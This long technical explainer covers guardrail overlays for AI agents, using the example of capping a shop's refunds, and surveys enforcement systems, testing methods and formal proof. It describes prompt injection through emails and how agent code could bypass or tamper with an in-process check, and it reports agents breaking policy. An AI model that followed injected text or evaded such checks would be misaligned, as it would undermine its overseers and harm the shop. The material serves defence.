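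The overlay should look up everything else itself, including the price from the order record and the customer's identity from the login. Sankar and colleagues went further in a second benchmark, DTap, where a reviewed contract for each of 199 tools fixes the form of the arguments and lists what a call reads or changes.

### What to record

A rule about a sum or a sequence depends on earlier steps, but the overlay rarely needs the whole history. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values for each task and updating them after every step. Their examples are the number of steps, the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, and whether somebody has given approval. For the £80 order, the overlay needs only the total refunded so far. It must keep this total itself and never take it from the model.

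A rule is weaker than it looks if the overlay records too little. FORGE's policy for an airline assistant blocks changes to a booking until the customer has confirmed, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and for any booking. A customer who agrees to change one booking therefore also satisfies the rule for cancelling another. For sensitive actions in DTap, Sankar and colleagues require a fresh confirmation that works only once. To enforce that, an overlay must record which action the customer confirmed and whether the agent has already used the confirmation.

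### The refund rule

The promise limits the sum of the refunds, so it isn't enough to require each refund to be at most the price. Suppose the price is £80 and the agent requests a £50 refund. The overlay allows it because £50 is less than £80, and allows a second £50 refund for the same reason. The customer has now received £100.

The overlay therefore records a total for the order, starting at 0, and applies this rule to each request:

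allow the refund only if total + amount ≤ 80, then set total to total + amount.

After a £50 refund, another £50 would bring the total to £100, so the overlay blocks it. A £30 refund would still pass.

Induction shows that the recorded total never exceeds 80. The total starts at 0, a refusal leaves it unchanged, and the overlay allows a refund only after checking that the new total is at most 80. The same argument fails for the first rule, because that rule permits a step from 50 to 100.

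The proof treats the check and the update as a single step. If two £50 requests arrive together and the overlay checks both before it updates the total, both checks use a total of 0 and both requests pass. A database can prevent this by locking the order until the overlay has finished with the first request. FORGE handles a similar problem by waiting to make each decision until its record includes everything that led to the action.

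The proof also assumes that the limit stays at £80. Suppose the shop refunds £50 and a staff member then removes an item, which lowers the order's price to £40. The total refunded now exceeds the price, although the overlay worked correctly. The shop can base the limit on the original price or make price changes pass through the overlay too.

The recorded total has to match the money that leaves the account. If the overlay records a refund only after the bank has paid it, a crash between the two steps leaves the total too low, and the shop may later pay out too much. If the overlay records the refund first and the payment then fails, the total is too high, and the overlay may block a refund that the customer is owed. Recording first is safer because staff can correct a wrongly blocked refund more easily than they can recover a payment.

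### When information is missing

If the order database is down when a request arrives, the overlay should refuse the refund. Refusing is a safe default here, though refusing a command would not be a safe default for a moving car.

The form of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. FORGE's policies use Datalog, a query language that treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the rule is "block an email if it contains secret data" and nobody has labelled a file as secret, an email containing that file can go out. A missing label blocks the email if the rule is instead "allow an email only if its contents are public". FORGE supports both kinds of rule and lets a block override a permission. When no rule applies, it uses the operator's chosen default, which for payments should be to refuse.

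An empty field can satisfy a rule by accident. One FORGE policy requires every destination in certain calls to come from a trusted source. A call with no destination would pass because there is nothing to check, so the policy needs a separate rule to block such calls.

### What existing systems block, and what this costs

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, the trigger might be a bank transfer, and the condition might be that the recipient is not a family member. The response can be to stop the action, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

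In one paper's test of handwritten rules, an agent that runs Python code received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. By the paper's counts, the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper claims over 90%, but its counts support that only if we leave out two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. Human reviewers let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.

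These rules are harder to get right than the refund rule because the action is an arbitrary program, and the conditions check its text for signs of danger. The results were better for a robot agent with a fixed set of actions such as "pick" and "pour". One rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, such as houseplants. With the rules on, the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that the language can express known hazards but are weaker evidence that it can handle unexpected ones. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average task took 10 to 25 seconds.

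An agent can also be misled by prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. A refund limit caps the damage from such an attack. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, aims to keep the injected text from determining the agent's actions.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as using two models. A "privileged" model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to read a customer's email and refund the order it mentions. The privileged model writes a short program that opens the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the order number, and calls the refund tool. Text in the email can't add a step that sends out the customer list, because the privileged model finished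 the program before the email was opened. The email could still supply the wrong order number, so CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks this against a policy before each tool call.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the right steps depend on the untrusted text. It also doesn't replace the refund rule, since the privileged model may misunderstand an honest request.

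FORGE tracks data through an existing agent without requiring a redesign. It records each message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Suppose an agent reads a document from a vendor and a secret file, then tries to email somebody outside the company. The graph connects the email to both sources. One rule marks everything that depends on untrusted input, another marks everything that depends on secret data, and a third blocks outgoing email with both marks.

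Within one conversation, this is close to a rule about the whole history, because FORGE assumes that each message from the model depends on everything in the model's input. The graph adds more when several agents work together or when a check must follow a particular event. In one case study, FORGE stops a coding agent from publishing code until a passing security scan has followed every edit. A fault that the scanner misses can still get through.

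The FORGE paper compares several defences on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, with five runs per defence. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current agents may complete more or fewer of the tasks. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
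|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the allowed tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow policy blocks every consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The provenance policy checks individual arguments, so it can still allow a payment after the agent has read an untrusted email, for instance if the recipient's details come from the user's request. Switching to the provenance policy nearly doubled the number of ordinary tasks completed and barely changed the success rate of attacks. Letting a model pick the tools reduced useful work less than either policy did, but it can't stop an attack that needs the same tool as the user's task. A team that handles payments might therefore choose one of the policies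 and accept the larger loss of useful work.

On τ²-bench, enforcement with FORGE raised average task success across three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 model-task combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one call. In the other 117, average success was 84.8% both with and without FORGE.

On τ²-bench, many of the blocked calls were mistakes, such as adding bags the customer had not requested, and the agent could correct them after FORGE returned an explanation. Precise rules can therefore improve an agent's work. On AgentDojo, the policies also blocked actions that users wanted, and rules that broad reduce what an agent gets done.

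Task success is a poor measure of compliance, however. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents violated the policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

### What a language model still does

A deterministic check may enforce a rule that a language model wrote. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that turns a company's policy document into guard code. A model matches each passage of the policy to the tools it concerns and writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests. A model then turns the examples into tests and rewrites the guard code until it passes them or the attempts run out. The agent's software runs the finished guard before each tool call.

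The tests used an airline's policy and 14 tools. GPT-4o, the best model at matching passages, found 77% of the relevant ones on average. Its overall score fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73 when unrelated policies were added to the document. Missing a relevant passage matters more than including an irrelevant one, because a reviewer can delete an irrelevant passage but may never notice that one is missing.

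Zwerdling and colleagues also wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change data. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from a correct, handmade match of passages to tools passed 82% of a tool's tests on average, and 54% for the worst tool. When GPT-4o did the matching, the average fell to 75%. Guards failed more often on allowed requests than on forbidden ones. A guard that crashes blocks the call, which is the wrong result only when the request is allowed.

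Later results are better. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model wrote 16 rules from an airline policy in one attempt, and they gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 handwritten checks. The rules omitted a ban on paying for flight changes with a travel certificate. Replaying the benchmark's recorded conversations did not reveal the omission, because these rules behaved exactly like a correct set on them.

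A solver can check that generated rules are consistent, but not that they match the document. *PolicyLLM*, which checks its rules with a solver, reports a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77 on a compliance benchmark, the best of ten methods it compared.

Human review helps but doesn't guarantee completeness. For τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues had software draft 45 rules for 43 tools and corrected them by hand, which produced 583 lines of Lean. Two of these rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy. FORGE's rules for the same benchmark omit a requirement that agents make only one tool call at a time. On airline tasks, agents broke this requirement in about a third of their tool-calling turns, with or without FORGE.

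Language models can also help enforce rules while the agent is running. In a privacy example, one of FORGE's rules uses a language model to check whether a reply gives reasons for somebody's absence. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong answer would be a privacy breach.

| System | What a language model may do | What code does |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | write rules; reconsider a flagged action | test the conditions and stop the action |
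| FORGE | translate a policy into rules; judge text for a rule | track what influenced an action and apply the rules |
| ToolGuard | match policy to tools; write guards and tests | run the guards |
| CaMeL | plan each task; extract values from untrusted data | track where values came from and check each call |
| LEANGUARD | draft rules for people to correct | apply the rules |

A team can limit its dependence on the model by having it write rules only before deployment and reviewing those rules before use. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a ToolGuard component with separate modes for generating guards and reusing them, so a team can review the guards before reusing them.

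Wang and colleagues describe errors a reviewer might find in generated rules. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of risky programs, but some protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. When required to avoid unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring. One of its driving rules stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, while the handwritten rule made the car follow, yield or overtake at a safe distance.

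### Where the check has to run

In computer security, a reference monitor is a check that guards every use of a resource. The idea goes back to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must meet three conditions. The system must always invoke it, a requirement called complete mediation. Nobody outside the trusted base should be able to tamper with it. And it must be small enough to test and analyse thoroughly.

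A library can meet these conditions if the model can only name a tool and its arguments, and ordinary code does the rest. The refund check is then a few lines long, and the model cannot change it.

But if the agent can write code that runs in the same process as the library, that code may be able to call the payment service directly, without invoking the overlay. It may also be able to change the overlay or its recorded total. Since the agent can add new code at any time, nobody can analyse everything in the process that might affect the check. The library may then meet none of the three conditions, even if its rule is correct.

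Kaptein and colleagues use "self-regulation" for guardrails that run inside the agent's process. They distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent asks for a verdict but could skip the request, from enforced compliance, in which no action can proceed without a verdict. They also suggest comparing a hash of the agent's definition with a registered copy at the start of each task. This detects changes made before the task but doesn't prevent changes during it.

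For a firm limit, the shop should move the check to a separate refund service. Only this service holds the rule, the recorded totals and the credentials for the payment account, and the agent can only send it requests. FORGE has a similar separation. Its policy engine verifies the identity behind each request outside the agent's process, and after approving a web request, it can add the credential.

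The operating system can close the other routes. It controls which files a process may open and which machines it may contact, whatever code the process runs. It doesn't track refunds or orders, so it can restrict the agent to the refund service but can't apply the £80 limit. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules for coding agents at this level. It uses 38 test rules from 15 software projects, 20 about single events and 18 about combinations of events. A coding agent translated the rules into policies, so the policies still need review even though the operating system enforces them.

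The library is still useful once the refund service enforces the limit, because it can explain a refusal to the agent early and catch ordinary mistakes before they reach the service. But the shop should rely on the service to keep its promise, because the agent's code cannot change the service's rule or totals.

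## Testing the overlay and stating what the tests show

The refund service's guarantee has to hold whatever the agent sends, so most of the service's tests don't need a language model. The team can replace the model with a generator, a small program that produces arbitrary outputs.

The generator should include calls that a model would rarely make, such as refunds of negative amounts, orders that don't exist, words in place of numbers, and calls that are cut off partway. It should send them as raw text, because the code that parses text into typed actions is part of the overlay and may also be wrong. Suppose a call contains two "amount" fields, 50 and 5,000. If the overlay reads the first, approves the call and forwards the original text, a payment service that reads the last will pay 5,000. A test that starts with an already parsed order number and amount can't detect this fault.

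Tests that don't run a model are fast. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes property tests for an air traffic control simulator that run 9,870 generated scenarios in about 1.4 seconds. An agent would need more than a day to do that many tasks at 10 seconds each, the low end of the averages in the AgentSpec tests. Tests without a model are also repeatable, because the generator produces the same calls whenever it starts from the same random seed. Their results remain valid when a vendor changes the model.

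### Generating sequences of calls

*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which developers write an executable specification and a test program checks it against many generated inputs. For the refund service, each input should be a whole sequence of calls, because the limit applies to their total. The test creates an £80 order and a fake payment service that adds up what it pays. After every call, the test checks that the total is at most £80.

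The rule so far allows a refund if total + amount ≤ 80 and then adds the amount to the total. Suppose the overlay accepts any whole number, including negative ones, and the payment service pays nothing for a negative amount. The generator might then produce this sequence:

| Call | Check | Recorded total | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 + 50 ≤ 80, allowed | 50 | £50 |
| −20 | 50 − 20 ≤ 80, allowed | 30 | £50 |
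| 50 | 30 + 50 ≤ 80, allowed | 80 | £100 |

The induction proof for this rule is still correct, because the recorded total never exceeds 80. But the total no longer matches the money paid. Refusing every amount that is not greater than zero fixes this.

A randomly generated failure may contain dozens of irrelevant calls, so property-based testing tools shrink it by deleting calls and moving numbers towards zero, keeping each change that still produces a failure. In the sequence above, deleting any call makes the failure disappear, but the first 50 can shrink to 31 and the −20 to −1. This leaves 31, −1, 50 and a payment of £81. The developer can see from the −1 that any negative amount is enough to cause an overpayment. The team keeps the short sequence as a regression test and runs it on every later version in case the fault returns.

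When the numbers are small, the team can test every sequence instead of a random selection. With a price of £3, amounts from −1 to 4 and at most four calls, there are 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 sequences. Testing the unrepaired rule on all of them, shortest first, finds the failure −1, 4. The equivalent for the £80 order is −1, 81, a shorter sequence than shrinking found. The repaired rule passes on all 1,554 sequences.

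Testing with small whole numbers doesn't reveal every fault. Suppose the code accepts decimal amounts and expresses the rule as "refuse if total + amount > 80". If the amount is the special value "not a number", this comparison is always false, so the overlay allows the refund. The total then also becomes "not a number", and every later refund passes. Python's standard JSON reader accepts this value, so the generator should include it.

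### Controlling timing and injecting faults

The failure with two simultaneous £50 calls depends on timing. Each call reads the total and then writes the new one, so the four steps can happen in six orders. In four of the six, both calls read before either writes, so both are allowed. But the time between a read and a write may be less than a millisecond, so a test that sends two calls at once could run thousands of times without triggering the failure. A better test pauses the first call after its read, starts the second, and then lets the first continue. Tools such as Fray help developers test concurrent programs on the Java virtual machine.

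The database can perform the check and the update as one operation instead of locking the order: "add 50 to this order's total if the result is at most 80". The service pays only if the database confirms the change. The regression test should use the same database software as the live system, because a simple substitute may handle one request at a time and hide the fault.

Fault injection means making part of the system fail on purpose. For example, the fake payment service can pay £50 but lose its reply. If the refund service tries again, the customer receives £100 while the recorded total is only £50. One fix is to send the same reference number with both attempts, which works if the bank ignores repeats. The regression test drops the reply again and checks that only one payment goes out. The team should also crash the service after each step in turn, and check that no money leaves when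 the order database is unavailable.

None of these tests shows that every payment passes through the service. To look for other routes, the team can set the service to refuse everything, call every tool the agent has, and check that the shop's test account loses no money. This check would expose a gift-card tool with its own access to the account, but not a password in a file that the agent could read.

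### Testing the tests

An overlay that refuses every refund would pass all the tests so far, so the team also needs a test that valid refunds go through. Canedo requires something similar for the simulator, because code that does too little can satisfy a safety rule. One fault in the simulator ended an aircraft's eligibility for an approach too early. A test that eligibility never lasted too long could not detect this.

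Mutation testing checks whether tests would notice a fault. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing ≤ with <, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A mutant that passes every test may reveal a gap. The table shows five mutants of the repaired refund rule and three possible tests:

| Change to the rule | Recorded total is at most 80 | Money paid is at most £80 | Valid refunds go through |
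|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the check that amount > 0 | misses | detects | misses |
| Never update the total | misses | detects | misses |
| Raise the limit from 80 to 90 | detects | detects | misses |
| Replace "≤ 80" with "< 80" | misses | misses | detects |
| Replace "amount > 0" with "amount ≥ 0" | misses | misses | misses |

The last mutant is harmless because its only effect is to let through refunds of zero. The test of the recorded total misses two serious faults because it relies on a number that the faulty code produces. It would also miss the raised limit if it read the limit from the overlay's settings instead of hard-coding 80.

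Canedo found this weakness in the tests of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that waiting aircraft fly. A planted fault lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the racetrack 24% narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When the tests took their expected values from published flight procedures instead, they detected 21 of 46 planted faults, up from 12. These results come from one system and one author, but any test that gets its expected answer from the code it is testing has the same weakness.

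Many teams instead measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. *Etna* (2026) presents mutation testing as the better measure because tests with higher coverage do not always find more bugs. In the refund example, the test of the recorded total can run every line of the rule and still miss the negative amount.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) is the best recent comparison of property-based tests with ordinary unit tests, which check individual examples. It used mutation testing on 40 projects and found that the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. But unit tests detected more in total. According to Canedo, they caught 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that either kind detected, while property-based tests caught 467. Only property-based tests caught the other 245,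 or about 15%, so a team benefits from having both. These figures exclude mutants that no test detected, and there can be many. In the simulator's collision-avoidance code, 165 of 253 mutants survived both kinds of test.

Ravi and Coblenz also found that tests which look for crashes, check types or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. A useful first property to test is therefore that no input makes the overlay crash. Of the mutants that property-based tests detected, 76% were caught within the first 20 inputs, so better properties will often help more than longer runs.

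Some faults appear only at an exact value. The mutant that replaces "≤ 80" with "< 80" rejects a £30 refund after a £50 one, but handles £29.99 and £30.01 correctly. A generator that picks any amount from 1 to 10,000 pence with equal probability would try exactly £30 once in 10,000 calls on average. It should often pick either the exact amount still refundable or one penny more.

Mutation testing can also miss faults, because it is based on the assumption that real faults are mostly small deviations from correct code. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) acknowledges that some bugs don't resemble mutants. If the team forgot to write a gift-card check, there is no such check to mutate.

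### Testing the model itself

The team may also want to know how often the model proposes an excessive refund, since each refusal delays a customer. This is a statistical question. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs would be about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. In general, the bound after n runs without a failure is about 3/n.

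At a million calls a day, a bound of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 failures a day. Published tests are often too small to support even this bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts in 73% of attempts.

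The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run per prompt can miss a failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. However, running one prompt 3,000 times measures the failure rate only for that prompt.

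Published counts are hard to compare because they don't all count the same thing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looks at zero and near-zero results that AI developers have reported. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A "0%" reported without counts can be even less informative, since it might mean no failures in 20 runs or 4 in 1,000 after rounding.

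### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Some systems need to be far more reliable than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy of such a system until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

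Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose we know nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. A repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs more testing to justify confidence in it.

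Neither paper claims that testing can never establish a low failure rate. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

An overlay's tests are so fast that it may look like such an exception, but the failure bound they give would apply to sequences from the generator, not to those that real customers and agents produce. At the speed of Canedo's tests, three billion call sequences would take about five days. If none failed, the 95% upper bound would be one failure in a billion sequences. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, adds that once computing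 is cheap, doubts about the test program and its expected answers matter more. For example, if the refund test checks only the recorded total, three billion successful runs would not reveal that the shop had paid out too much.

They also distinguish evidence that a system has no faults from evidence that it rarely fails. The team should aim for the first kind for the overlay. A short rule, a proof by induction and tests that the code follows the rule support the claim that the overlay never pays too much. For the language model, the team can usually show only a low failure rate.

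### When an attacker picks the inputs

A statistical bound describes inputs like those in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always makes the model request an excessive refund. A test with 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of including none of these prompts. The true failure rate is 0.01%, so the bound of 0.1% is correct. But an attacker who finds one of these prompts can send it every time, making the failure rate 100%. Testing more random prompts would tighten the bound for ordinary customers but would not bound the failure rate under attack.

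Random tests of the overlay also cover only a sample of possible sequences, so an attacker might find one that the generator missed. The induction proof covers every sequence, and the tests are meant to find places where the code or the payment system departs from the proof's assumptions.

### Wording the claim

"We tested our assistant thoroughly and found no unsafe refunds" doesn't tell a customer what the shop tested or what it promises. An honest claim states the property, its scope, the assumptions, the evidence and the known gaps. For the refund service, it could look like this, with invented test results:

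| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | The service never pays more in refunds on an order than its original price. |
| Scope | Version 3.2 of the refund service, with any model and any prompt. |
| Assumptions | The recorded price is right, only this service can make refund payments, and the bank ignores repeated reference numbers. |
| Evidence | An induction proof of the rule; no overpayment in 100,000 random call sequences, all 1,554 small ones and all six orders of two simultaneous calls; tests with lost replies and crashes. The tests detected four of five mutants, and the fifth was harmless. |
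| Known gaps | We have not tested three or more simultaneous calls. The claim does not cover gift cards or whether a customer deserved the refund. |

The claim about the model should be separate, and it needs a confidence level: "In 3,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's customers, this version of the model never proposed an excessive refund. We are 95% confident that it proposes one in fewer than 0.1% of similar conversations. This does not cover customers who try to manipulate the model." The shop has to withdraw this statement when it changes the model. It can keep the claim about the refund service until somebody changes the service, the database or the connection to the bank.

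## Deciding when to prove the overlay's own code correct

The refund service's claim rests on an induction proof about its rule and on tests that the code follows the rule. The proof treats amounts as ordinary whole numbers, but the integers a program stores can have a maximum size. Suppose the team writes the service in Java and stores pence as 32-bit integers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. After a £50 refund, the recorded total is 5,000 pence. If the agent then requests 2,147,483,647 pence, the sum doesn't fit into 32 bits and wraps around to −2,147,478,649. That is below the limit of 8,000 pence, so the service pays out more than £21 million.

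Only 5,000 amounts trigger the fault at this point, and a generator that picks amounts from 1 to 10,000 pence never produces one. The team can easily fix the fault by checking that the amount is at most 8,000 minus the total, a subtraction that can't wrap around. But similar faults could remain even if the tests pass.

A proof about the code would cover every amount. The overlay is ordinary software, so the obstacles to proving properties of large neural networks don't apply. The proof can still take a lot of work, and several easier methods provide part of the same assurance.

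### Searching a design for bad states

A model checker takes a description of a design, usually far simpler than the code, and visits every state the design can reach. This suits three or more simultaneous refunds, the gap the shop admitted in its claim. The steps of two calls can run in only six orders, but those of three calls can run in 90 and those of ten in about 2.4 × 10^15, too many to test. Many orders lead to the same state, though, and the checker explores each state only once. Each call is waiting, has read the total or has finished, so ten calls have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of stages. Tracking the numbers each call has read adds more states, but the total is still far smaller than the number of orders.

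TLA+ is a widely used language for such descriptions. The designers of one governance system for AI agents, demonstrated on drug doses for children with cancer, used it to look for actions that break the rules. The checker searched the model exhaustively, generating 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, and found no violation. But the real design involves secure hardware and policies synchronized across several machines, and a model with 324 states must leave out most of the detail of both. Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a correct design into code.

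### Checking a policy with a solver

A solver can check a written policy for all possible requests at once. For example, AWS's refund policy was meant to allow "$500 or less" but permits only amounts below $500. To catch this error, the team writes the intended rule as a second formula and asks the solver for an amount that one allows and the other refuses, and the solver returns 500. This works only if the second formula is right. If the same person writes "less than 500" both times, the solver finds no difference.

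Moon and Varshney cite VeriGuard, a system for agents, as an example of verifying generated policy code. Before deployment, VeriGuard clarifies what the user wants, turns this into a precise specification, and generates a policy. It then tests the policy and tries to prove that it meets the specification, revising it until the tests pass and the proof succeeds. At run time, VeriGuard checks each proposed action against the finished policy. The proof covers only the policy, so the software that reads and applies the policy needs separate evidence that it is correct.

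### Proving a model and testing the code against it

AWS took on that second problem for Cedar, its policy language. Its engineers wrote the engine twice, as a short executable model in Lean and as fast production code in Rust. They proved theorems about the model, for example that it refuses a request unless some policy permits it, and that one matching "forbid" overrides any number of "permits". They used differential testing, not proof, to check the Rust code. A generator produces policies and requests, a program runs both versions on them, and any difference in their answers points to a bug.

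*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that work on the proofs revealed four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. Differential and property-based testing revealed 21 more in various parts of Cedar. Testing therefore found most of the known bugs, but the model made that testing stronger by supplying an independent answer for any input the generator produced.

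For the refund service, a model would need only a few lines, and the team already has a generator to drive it. This method probably gives the most benefit for the effort of all the methods here. It would still miss the £21 million refund unless the generator tried very large amounts.

### Proving the code itself

To cover every input, a proof has to connect the code to the model, usually by refinement. The model of the refund service has one number, the total paid, and one kind of step, which pays an amount if the total stays within £80. The real service also has database rows, reference numbers and retries. The proof pairs each state of the service with a state of the model, then shows that every step the service can take either matches a permitted step of the model or leaves the model unchanged. For example, a retry that the bank ignores leaves the model unchanged. The £21 million refund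 matches no permitted step, so the proof fails at that step and the programmer can see why.

Moon and Varshney's theorem about PocketFlow relates an abstract state machine, whose every step obeys the policy, to a second one that describes how the framework operates. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks the proof. It also checks an executable version against the second machine, and its compiler translates that version into Python. The theorem does not cover the running Python, so a user has to trust the compiler, the Python runtime, the operating system and a small piece of code that passes in the model's actions. Dafny has not checked the ordinary PocketFlow package. Moon and Varshney advise running the verified layer inside a sandbox to limit the damage from faults in the software beneath it.

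*PerMIT* (2026) proves properties of another overlay, a gate that protects an agent's stored memory from tampering, and is unusually clear about what the proof covers. Lean checked the guarantees for a single user, but not the protocol for sharing memory among users or the bounds on probabilities. The paper also lists ten differences in modelling, as well as errors in the specification that the researchers found only when they formalised it. An assessor should expect a list like this from anyone who claims to have verified an overlay.

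A team with existing code can translate it into a proof language. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) does this for production cryptography and uses AI systems to complete the proofs. The translator is then part of the trusted base, since a mistranslation would produce a valid proof about a different program.

### What proofs used to cost

For decades, most teams didn't attempt such proofs because they took too much work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, had taken around 20 person-years. About 9 of these went into tools and libraries and 11 into the kernel proof itself, while designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2. In the same year, Xavier Leroy estimated that CompCert, a verified C compiler, had taken roughly 3 person-years.

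At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving a 300-line refund service correct would take one person about four and a half months. This is a rough guide, because a kernel is harder to reason about per line than a spending limit.

AI systems have reduced the effort needed to prove code correct, though it is hard to tell by how much. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one person directed parallel coding agents to move CompCert from Rocq, an older proof assistant, to Lean in about six weeks. The agents had a finished proof to follow, so the result doesn't show that they could have produced the original proof in that time.

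*ProofCoder* (2026) reports the cost of proving individual lemmas. On 200 lemmas from a software-verification competition, one set-up with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, proved 111, at an average of 52 cents and 12 minutes each. It proved 22 of the 30 lemmas about integer overflow, the fault in the Java example, but only 58 of the 121 about loop invariants. The paper also reports that a newer model substantially improved the results of a rival tool. At these prices, computing is a small expense, and most of the money goes to specifying the software and handling the unproved lemmas.

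### Signal's encryption in four weeks

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof about the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presents AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proved the protocol's core protections in Lean in four weeks.

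The researchers chose the compiled program as their target instead of its source code, so the compiler does not have to be right. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the stages. Agents first defined in Lean how the instructions, registers and memory of a 64-bit Arm processor work, along with the system calls of Linux. People and agents then drafted the specifications, and the agents produced 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect the program's instructions to those definitions. (The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's own post gives a lower figure, "over three million lines".)

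Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to read the trusted base. Libnanews' *Signal* puts it at about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, three times the length of seL4's C code. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components behave as described. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck.

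The researchers also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs, as in mutation testing, and the system proved the altered code insecure each time. This shows that the specifications are strong enough to exclude those two faults, though two is a small sample.

The proof covers less than headlines about a verified Signal suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library. It doesn't cover the phone app either, so code added to the app to copy messages before encryption would not contradict any theorem.

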